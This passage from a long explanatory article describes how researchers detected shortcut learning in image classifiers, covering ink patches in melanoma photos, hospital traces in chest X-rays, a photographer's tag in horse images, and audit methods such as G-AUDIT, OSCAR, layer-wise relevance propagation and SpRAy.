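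Editing an image can change a classifier's score for reasons unrelated to the cue, so Nauta and colleagues also tested the effect of editing itself. When they filled in random areas of images that had no patches, most scores barely changed. When they put artificial skin where a patch would have been pasted, the scores did not fall by a comparable amount, so the patch itself had caused the drop, not the loss of what it covered. In a few of the random edits, covering a ruler lowered the malignancy score, which suggested that rulers might be a second shortcut.

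They then removed the spurious correlation by replacing the patches in the training images with artificial skin, and trained the classifier again. Removing patches from the test images now changed the answer for only 0.6% of benign moles. But pasting patches into malignant images still reduced sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%, so the new classifier had not learned to ignore patches. It may have reacted unpredictably to them because its training images contained none.

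Nauta and colleagues point out that their method measures a cue's effect over a whole dataset, without anyone checking heat maps one by one. However, a developer has to know what the cue is and be able to cut it out of the image.

In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to add one artefact at a time to a picture. This produced controlled pairs of images, with and without the artefact, and made it easier to test several kinds of artefact in one study. Across three public datasets, classifiers were most sensitive to ink, rulers and coloured patches. These results suggest that the fault in Moleanalyzer-Pro was not peculiar to one company's product.

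Jin and Ghassemi also found that classifiers trained on whole images did better than those trained on the lesion alone. So cropping is not an obvious remedy, even though it gave the best results with Moleanalyzer-Pro. The skin around a lesion may contain useful information as well as misleading cues, and cropping every training image removes both.

### Generated images that reveal cues without a location

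DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, used counterfactual images to look for the cues that five classifiers relied on, including cues that, unlike objects, cannot be cut out or covered. A counterfactual image is a realistic variation of a photograph that gets a different answer from the classifier. Two of the classifiers were consumer phone apps, and another was an early version of a product that later gained approval in Europe. The University of Washington's Allen School describes the method in *More than skin deep*.

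The audit had three stages:

1. The researchers trained an image generator alongside each classifier. From one photograph of a lesion, it produced a version that the classifier would call benign and another that it would call malignant.
2. Dermatologists compared the two versions, said which looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they could see.
3. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared and which answer it favoured.

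All five classifiers relied partly on signs that dermatologists use, such as darker or irregular pigment and more colours. But at least one also responded to hair or to pinkness in the surrounding skin, which can depend on the lighting. Darker pictures and cooler colours affected one classifier's results.

A heat map would help little with cues such as colour balance, which have no location. Even a bright area over the lesion would not show whether the lesion's shape, texture or colour mattered. Su-In Lee, who co-led the work, said saliency maps are "not suited to capturing these medically relevant factors". The counterfactual images have a different weakness because the generator may change several things at once. If skin turns pinker and hair disappears in the same image, the dermatologists can list both changes but can't tell which one altered the classifier's answer. They can also list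 only the differences they notice.

An audit can give wrong answers, so researchers need to test it on classifiers whose deciding features they already know. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. Their image generator had a separate control for each of seven structures that dermatologists look for, such as blood vessels or a network of pigment. They turned up one control at a time and recorded how much a classifier's score changed. To check the method, they trained other classifiers to detect one chosen structure instead of cancer. If the audit worked, turning up the control for that structure should change the score most.

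The audit failed the first version of this test. One classifier was supposed to detect a bluish-white veil over the lesion, but it reacted more strongly to blood vessels and pigmentation. Rahman and colleagues traced the problem to a spurious correlation they had accidentally introduced through the training images. The veil was so rare in these images that those labelled as having more or less of it differed far more in their blood vessels than in the veil itself.

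They then paired training images that differed mainly in the chosen structure and repeated the test for four structures. The audit identified the targets of all 16 new classifiers. A rival method, which looks for each structure in the network's internal activity, identified 11.

This is good evidence that the audit can identify what a classifier relies on, but only for those four structures, none of which was an artefact such as ink. The controls also overlapped, and turning up pigmentation added more veil than pigmentation by the researchers' own measure. Classifiers trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses sometimes gave statistically significant responses too, even though they had no real pattern to learn. A developer using this kind of audit would therefore need to compare its results with those from shuffled data before drawing a conclusion.

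### Looking for shortcuts in the data before training

All these checks need a trained model. G-AUDIT, developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, examines the dataset instead. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to rank the possible shortcuts in a dataset before training a model on it. A journal published the work in July 2026, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

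The method starts from information recorded about each image, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. Drenkow and colleagues call each item an attribute. An attribute is a possible shortcut if it helps to predict the diagnosis (utility) and a model can recognise it from the image (detectability).

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the diagnosis $Y$:

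$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose half the moles in a collection are malignant, and ink appears on 90% of the malignant moles and 10% of the benign ones. The uncertainty is 1 bit before we know about the ink and 0.47 bits after, so the utility of ink is 0.53. The researchers also adjust the result for chance, because an attribute with many values can seem informative by accident.

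To measure detectability, they train a separate network to predict the attribute from the image and calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. When the disease affects the image, they train one network on the malignant cases and another on the benign ones. Otherwise, a network might appear to detect an attribute when it had only detected cancer, which was more common among cases with that attribute.

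Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the 25,331 training images of the ISIC 2019 collection, leaving out those with missing information:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

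The year and the image dimensions rank highest, although none of them has a medical connection with cancer. They probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. ICT Health reports that one contributing clinic saw mainly high-risk patients, while another was a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancers and a different camera. Chest X-ray models have used similar traces of the hospital as a shortcut. The researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions before the audit, but the network could still recover the original height and width from other traces.

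A utility of 0.05 is small. In a collection split evenly between malignant and benign moles, a yes-or-no cue with that utility would match the diagnosis about 63% of the time. To estimate how much harm such a cue could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it followed the diagnosis and trained a classifier each time. They then tested the classifier on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. At the utilities they had measured, the AUC fell by about 0.2. That is roughly a worst case, because the artificial mark was perfectly visible and real cues rarely reverse completely.

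An earlier version of the method, described in *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably detected artificial marks that were almost invisible. A person looking at heat maps could easily miss such faint marks, so detecting them is an advantage of examining the data. *Data AUDIT* also compares its findings with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models.

G-AUDIT can rank only the attributes that someone has recorded. The ISIC 2019 table has no row for ink or rulers, even though rulers were common in the photographs from one clinic. If a company had recorded whether each training image contained ink, G-AUDIT could have alerted it to the problem Winkler and colleagues found, assuming their explanation is correct. Drenkow and colleagues also stress that an expert has to decide whether a high-ranking attribute is spurious. Age, for instance, could be a legitimate clue to cancer. A high rank shows only that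 a model could use the attribute, so developers would still need a paired test or an external test of the finished model.

### A sticker on the camera

Ink gets into photographs by accident, but people can also mislead a skin-cancer classifier on purpose. Junsei Oda and Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan tested whether a nearly invisible sticker on a phone's camera could change the results of three commercial apps. *Skin Cancer Detection Apps Shown Vulnerable to Camera Sticker Hacks, Study Finds* (Flinn, 2025) reports that the sticker had a faint pattern and looked much like an ordinary protective film.

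Oda and Takemoto did not need the apps' code. They trained their own models on a public dataset of about 10,000 skin images, used these models to prepare the stickers, and ran the apps with the stickers attached. The attack succeeded on 50% to 80% of melanoma images across the apps, while images of benign moles were less affected, so missed cancers are a particular concern. The sticker also continues to affect photographs until someone removes it. The researchers suggest that people could use such a sticker to commit insurance fraud or sabotage a competitor, though they demonstrated only that the attack works.

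The apps' developers could not have predicted this result from a heat map of an ordinary photograph, because an app that relied on the right part of a mole could still fail once a faint pattern altered the whole picture. The sum of the absolute gradients, which they could have calculated from their own models, would have been more relevant. A large sum would have been a reason for concern, though a small one would not have ruled out the attack.

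The sum also could not have given them the figure of 50% to 80%. It assumes that an attacker can change each pixel independently. A sticker on a lens can produce only certain blurred patterns, and the same sticker has to work on many different photographs. The real danger could therefore be much smaller than the sum suggests.

Both developers and outsiders can measure the failure directly by running the classifier on altered images. Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025), in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, found that three attack methods that need no access to a model's internals reliably made skin-image classifiers less accurate. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* reports a test of five network designs against a standard set of attacks. All five were highly vulnerable after ordinary training, and adversarial training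 protected some of them much better than others.

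## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A chest X-ray contains traces of the hospital that took it, such as text in the corners, the scanner's settings and the way staff position patients. If one hospital sees far more cases of a disease than another, a model trained on images from both can use those traces to predict the disease. Two studies, one of pneumonia and one of COVID-19, found models doing this. Both found the problem by testing the models on images from another hospital, and made heat maps only afterwards.

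### Pneumonia detectors at three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They used the Indiana images only as an external test set. The table gives the AUC of each neural network on each set of test images.

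| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it correctly cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free images from the two training hospitals but only 23% of those from Indiana.

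The bottom row also shows that, on either hospital's images alone, this network did about as well as one trained at that hospital. It had an advantage only when the test mixed the two, where it reached 0.931 because it could also use an image's hospital as evidence of pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, partly because many of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861.

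Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. A further network correctly classified all 6,254 Mount Sinai images it was tested on as coming from either the emergency department or the inpatient wards. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia rates also differed between the departments, so even a model built for a single hospital could learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

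A network that can recognise a hospital doesn't necessarily use that ability to diagnose pneumonia. The best evidence that it does comes from an experiment in which the researchers varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital. Each set of images came from 10,000 patients per hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The network scored higher on new images from the same two hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on these images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Reversing the rates gave an internal AUC of 0.849 and an Indiana AUC of 0.683.

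Zech and colleagues made heat maps for the network that identified the hospital, not for the pneumonia detectors. They divided each image into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The maps also highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. If a developer cropped out the token, most of the remaining image would still reveal the hospital.

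The Indiana results are less certain than the others because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The drop there was statistically significant only for the network trained on both hospitals. That network also had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, though the confidence intervals overlap, so there is no sign that combining the two hospitals' data made it worse for Indiana's patients. The harm was that anyone relying on its internal score would have greatly overestimated its performance in Indiana.

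### COVID-19 detectors built from mixed datasets

In 2020, researchers published many models that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Few images of the new disease were available, so the researchers often took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly.

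In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested what models learn from such data. They rebuilt a typical model from published descriptions because developers had usually shared instructions rather than trained models. They created and audited hundreds of variants to account for chance differences in training, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

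Their first dataset followed the usual approach, combining 408 COVID-19 images from websites and the figures of scientific papers with 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic. They expected the second dataset, whose positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain, to contain fewer spurious correlations. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

DeGrave and colleagues found that the AUC of networks trained on the first dataset fell from 0.995 on new images from that dataset to 0.70 on the Spanish images. The AUC of networks trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.992 to 0.76 when they were tested on the first dataset, so choosing images from one region had not solved the problem. Since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost about 60% and 47% of their advantage over chance.

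The researchers checked several other possible causes of this fall. Simpler networks did no better on external data. The two datasets also defined COVID-19 differently. Pictures chosen for scientific papers tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained.

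They turned to attribution only after that, using expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of the disease would appear. But they often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in these places. The edges probably mattered because patients stood or sat differently in the two collections.

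These maps raised specific suspicions, which the researchers tested in two ways. First, they trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original networks reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis. This confirmed that the generators had changed features the networks used, but it didn't show how much each change contributed.

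In the second test, the researchers edited one feature at a time by hand. In one pair of images, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01 on a log-odds scale, so the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, although the network still classified it as positive. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more.

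In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the score from −11.24 to −4.77. The estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1 in 100, which was not enough by itself to change the diagnosis.

The external test showed that the networks' near-perfect scores would not hold elsewhere, but it could not show which parts of the image to edit. The researchers used attribution to choose those parts. Their edits confirmed that the markers and shoulder position affected the scores, by the same reasoning as in the paired tests with ink on moles.

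### Whether these models were used on patients

Neither study tested its networks on patients during treatment. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme with stored images, and DeGrave and colleagues trained their networks solely to audit them. According to the Allen School (2021), at least one of the published COVID-19 models that the second study imitated, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether staff used it for diagnosis or only for research.

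DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent". Doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests, and hospitals were wary of the legal risk of relying on a little-tested model. These X-ray studies are therefore evidence of how models fail, not of harm to patients, unlike the tests of the skin-cancer product already on the market.

### What an external test can miss

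An external test misses any shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a network could gain accuracy from sex alone. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images, and the difference was similar in both datasets. Shortcuts may therefore have contributed to the external test scores of 0.70 and 0.76 too. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance reflected signs of the disease.

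Some shortcuts may work at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube and score well wherever doctors use this treatment. But it would be of little use in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube and the diagnosis matters most.

Covering the relevant part of the image can reveal such a problem without data from a second hospital. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 93,203 Spanish chest X-rays, some complete and others with the lungs hidden or with only the lungs visible. The network trained on complete images detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.86 when they covered the lungs, but 0.47, no better than guessing, when they showed the lungs alone.

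Fluid collects around the lungs, so an image cut to their exact outline can leave out the evidence. This may explain part of the surprising result. When the researchers showed a rectangle containing the lungs and their immediate surroundings, the AUC rose to 0.91. But networks trained and tested on images with that rectangle blanked out still reached AUCs of at least 0.85 for fluid and 0.74 for pneumonia, which is hard to explain without cues from outside the chest.

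Sourget and colleagues also ran an external test on complete NIH images. At detecting fluid, the network trained on complete images scored 0.72, and the one trained with the rectangle blanked out scored 0.58. The lower score fits a shortcut that existed only in the Spanish data, but it may also reflect the absence of lungs from the second network's training images. The same masking gave a more reassuring result on photographs of the eye, where the networks did little better than chance when the researchers hid the part that doctors use to diagnose glaucoma.

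*RoentMod* describes a paired test for confusion between diseases. A generator adds the signs of one disease to a healthy X-ray, and researchers check whether a model also raises its scores for other diseases. The study found such rises in existing models. A rise isn't automatically an error, since different lung diseases can look alike.

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers and concluded that most current medical-imaging studies neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

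### Shortcuts that nobody can see

It's much harder for a reviewer to object to a heat map that highlights the knee in a knee X-ray than to one that highlights a marker in the corner. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a study in which researchers trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models did better than they should have, since knees contain no such information. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on misleading language about AI, describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate.

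The models probably used differences between clinics and their equipment. For example, if patients at one clinic drank less beer and that clinic had its own type of scanner, the traces the scanner left in its images would help to predict beer drinking. The researchers tried to remove such cues with little success, because a model that lost one cue would start using another. One model could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

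As with a bright patch over a mole, a bright patch over the kneecap can't show whether the model used the shape of the bone or the fine grain that a particular scanner leaves across the whole image. The problem is obvious in the beer example only because the prediction is absurd. If the same traces had helped a model predict arthritis, a bright patch over the joint would have looked like evidence of good medical reasoning.

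*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to search a dataset for such cues. It uses networks called "detectives", each of which responds to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a model trained on those images could use the same property. The method found that both sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists. It found neither shortcut in three datasets assembled by medical professionals, although those could still contain cues that none of the detectives responds to.

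### Hip fractures and the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used matching to test for invisible cues. Their model detected fractures in hip X-rays from Mount Sinai with an AUC of 0.78. Other models used the same images to identify the scanner (AUC 1.00) and to predict whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as urgent (AUC 0.79). Both the scanner and the urgency can be related to fractures, because hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different departments.

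The researchers couldn't remove the scanner's effect from an image, so they changed which images they tested the model on. They matched each X-ray showing a fracture with one without a fracture from a patient who was as similar as possible. If the model had been detecting broken bone, this matching should have made little difference to its performance.

- With controls chosen at random, the AUC was 0.77.
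- With patients matched by age and sex, it was 0.76.
- With matching by weight for height, pain and recent falls as well, it was 0.67.
- With matching by the scanner, department, urgency and other hospital records too, it was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

A developer who had checked only age and sex would have found nothing wrong. The last result shows that the model depended on the patient and hospital information as a whole, but not how much it depended on the scanner. The result also comes from a weak model. To save time, the researchers had reduced each image to ten numbers before training the fracture detector, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. With so little detail, the model may have had no realistic chance of learning what a fracture looks like.

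Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on the results of a stronger model from the University of Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although they had fewer patient and hospital records to match on. The model's developers had trained it on about twice as many images and used one network to crop each X-ray to the hip joint so that a second could examine the joint at high resolution. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that the cropping may have removed some of the misleading cues.

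They also warn that a doctor who adds a patient's recent fall to the model's score counts the same evidence twice if the model has already used signs of the fall. In a simulation, combining the model's score with patient information as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that took account of the overlap.

### Comparing rankings instead of looking at maps

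*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes OSCAR, a method that compares heat maps without relying on anyone to judge them by eye. It tests whether a model's heat maps highlight the same regions as those of another model trained to recognise a suspected cue, such as the patient's sex. In the chest X-ray experiment, which involved detecting fluid around the lungs, the researchers created a strong spurious correlation between sex and fluid. They took 4,975 of the 5,000 training images with fluid from women and 4,975 of the 5,000 without fluid from men.

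The method has five steps:

1. Train two more models for comparison. One detects fluid but learns from equal numbers of men and women with and without it, and the other predicts sex.
2. Make a heat map from each of the three models for every test image.
3. Divide every image into the same regions, average the attributions in each region and rank the regions by importance.
4. Take the median rank of each region across all the images, which gives one overall ranking per model.
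5. Calculate how closely the tested model's ranking follows the sex model's, after allowing for what both share with the balanced model.

The last step uses a partial correlation. Write $T$ for the tested model's ranking, $S$ for the sex model's and $B$ for the balanced model's, and $\rho$ for the ordinary correlation between two of them. Then

$$\rho_{TS \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TS} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{TB}^2)(1 - \rho_{SB}^2)}}.$$

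Suppose $T$ and $S$ have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with $B$. The partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.73, so the tested model resembles the sex model in a way that the balanced model doesn't explain. If the correlation between $T$ and $S$ were 0.25, the partial correlation would be zero. To check that a result is not due to chance, the researchers shuffle the regions 10,000 times and recalculate the partial correlation each time.

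For chest X-rays, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 with one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 with another. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more images of men with fluid and women without it to the training set, as it should if it measures reliance on the shortcut. The method also gave high values for photographs of faces, where hair colour was linked to gender, and for brain scans, where Alzheimer's disease was linked to sex.

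Achara and colleagues also tested how well they could predict a patient's sex from the networks' internal activity. The results were almost the same for the biased chest X-ray network (an AUC of 0.92) and the balanced one (0.91), although the biased network relied far more on sex. Information can therefore be present in a network without having much effect on its diagnosis, which is a reason for caution about the earlier studies, in which networks could identify the hospital or the scanner.

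OSCAR can also map the regions that contribute most to the correlation. In face images, these were mainly around the lower face. When the researchers reduced the influence of such regions, one network's accuracy in its worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%. In chest X-rays, the contributions were spread across the image, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. The same correction did little for the chest X-ray networks, raising accuracy in the worst group from 26% to 30% for one and lowering it from 35% to 33% for the other.

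The method works only if the images are aligned, so that a region shows roughly the same part of the body in every image. Developers also need to suspect a cue and have a record of it for each image. With that record, they could instead measure accuracy separately for men and women with and without the disease. In these experiments, that simpler test had exposed the shortcut before the researchers calculated any correlations.

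## An image classifier that used a photographer's tag to recognise horses

Tests at other hospitals exposed the shortcuts in chest X-rays, but researchers found one in ordinary photographs by looking at heat maps, without suspecting the cue beforehand. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) tested two very different models on it in *Analyzing Classifiers*.

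One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small-scale patterns in a photograph and combines them using a linear formula. The other was a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table gives each model's average precision, which measures how well it ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

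| Object | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Average of all 20 | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The models were almost equally good at finding horses, but the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a small tag naming their source. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, in both the training and the test data. The tagged photographs came from a single online collection of horse pictures.

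Using the tag raised the classifier's score on the held-out test, so the test did not expose the problem. Comparing the two models' scores would not have exposed it either, because the scores differed most for other animals, such as birds, dogs and sheep.

The tag can't explain the whole 80.5%, since four fifths of the horse photographs didn't have it. Many of those showed riding competitions, and in these the classifier relied partly on the hurdles. It recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

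Bach and colleagues measured this reliance on surroundings with a ratio. PASCAL VOC includes a rectangle drawn around each object, so they divided the average attribution of the pixels outside the rectangle by the average inside it:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average attribution outside the rectangle}}{\text{average attribution inside the rectangle}}.$$

Only positive attributions count towards the ratio. The Fisher vector classifier's ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes. The measure is rough because a rectangle around a slanting aeroplane also contains a lot of sky.

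Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one model used the tag. The Fisher vector classifier takes separate measurements from fixed areas of the picture, including each quarter, which makes it easy to learn a rule about one corner. The neural network had already been trained on ImageNet pictures of zebras and horses, so it had less need of the tag. It was also trained on a different edition of PASCAL VOC, from 2012, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

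### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the model's score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron, or computing unit, receives a share of the score, called its relevance, and divides it among its own inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

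$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to that neuron, which is the input's value multiplied by the connection's weight.

Consider a tiny horse detector with two inputs, a tag and a mane, which both have the value 1. Two neurons, A and B, combine them:

- A = 3 × tag + 1 × mane = 4
- B = 1 × tag + 1 × mane = 2
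- score = 2 × A + 1 × B = 10

The method then works backwards:

1. A contributed 8 of the 10 points and B contributed 2, so their relevances are 8 and 2.
2. The tag supplied three quarters of A's total, so A passes 6 to the tag and 2 to the mane.
3. The tag and the mane contributed equally to B, so B passes 1 to each.
4. The tag ends up with 7 and the mane with 3, which add up to the original 10.

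Because the total stays the same at every layer, a developer can add up the attributions in one region to find its share of the score. The shares can still be wrong, since dividing the score equally among all the pixels would also preserve the total. In the example, removing the tag would lower the score from 10 to 3, which exactly matches the tag's share of 7, but that match depends on the detector being linear.

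Negative contributions can make relevance scores very large. If the tag contributes 3 to a neuron and the mane −2.9, the sum is only 0.1, and the formula gives the tag 30 times the neuron's own relevance. One remedy is to slightly increase the size of the denominator, although total relevance is then no longer exactly conserved. Another is to distribute relevance separately over the positive and negative contributions.

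Lapuschkin and colleagues used the first remedy for the Fisher vector classifier and the second for the neural network. They also had to spread relevance evenly over small patches for the Fisher vector classifier, so its maps look coarser partly because of the method rather than what the classifier used.

Bach and colleagues checked the Fisher vector maps by replacing parts of the image information with random values, starting with the parts that had the highest attributions. The score fell faster than when they chose the parts at random. This shows that the maps contain some information about the classifier, but it is a weak test because a random order is easy to improve on.

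### Removing the tag and pasting it onto a car

More direct evidence came from comparing images with and without the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They also made an image of a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse. When they pasted the tag into the corner of that image, the classifier detected a horse.

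The original Clever Hans failed a similar test. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse couldn't answer when it couldn't see the questioner's face.

Lapuschkin and colleagues show only a few edited photographs and don't report how often a pasted tag works. But they found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of tagged horses than untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the neural network. The tagged and untagged horses were in different photographs, so something other than the tag could have contributed.

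Comparing results on photographs with and without hurdles can mislead, because a model may do better on those with hurdles without relying on the hurdles themselves. Both models seemed to do better on these photographs, but the neural network's heat maps highlighted the horses, which photographers had often caught from the front in mid-jump. Editing out the hurdles would have been a more direct test.

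Relying on a shortcut such as the tag also makes the classifier vulnerable to adversarial attack. An outsider who knows about the tag can fool the classifier by pasting it into another picture with an ordinary image editor. Unlike an attacker who computes an imperceptible change, this person needs no gradients or access to the model. They can also hide a horse from the classifier by cropping out the tag.

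A standard robustness test could easily miss this attack. Suppose the tag changes 2,000 pixels by 0.5 each, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The distance is then 0.5 × √2,000, or about 22, by the measure Organisation D used in its content filter. The search for the smallest successful change in the mole picture stopped at 1.6. A search like that would normally find some faint pattern long before it reached anything like a tag. A test that limited every pixel to a change of 0.02 would exclude the tag. Developers could make a model more resistant to faint changes without learning that a visible tag still fools it.

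### Sorting heat maps into groups

Nobody can look at every heat map for a large dataset, as Organisation B found with its 100 million video frames. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort the maps into groups, so that a person has to look at only a few from each. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every photograph of one class, such as horses.
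2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the attributions in each cell.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Find groups of maps that have many links within the group and few to the rest.
5. Look at examples from each group, especially any group that is clearly separate.

The fourth step uses a method called spectral clustering. Write $W$ for a table with a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and $D$ for a table with each map's number of links on the diagonal. The method calculates $L = D - W$. Suppose there are four maps, of which two highlight a corner and two highlight a horse, and each is linked only to its twin. Then

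$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix, numbers that summarise its structure, are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros equals the number of completely separate groups, here two. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joined the two pairs, the eigenvalues would be about 0, 0.1, 2.0 and 2.1, and the jump after the second value would still indicate two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$ to compare classes of different sizes.

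SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted the hurdles and other competition scenery. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide photographs. The neural network's maps formed only one main group. The photographs themselves also formed one main group, so sorting them would not have revealed the tag.

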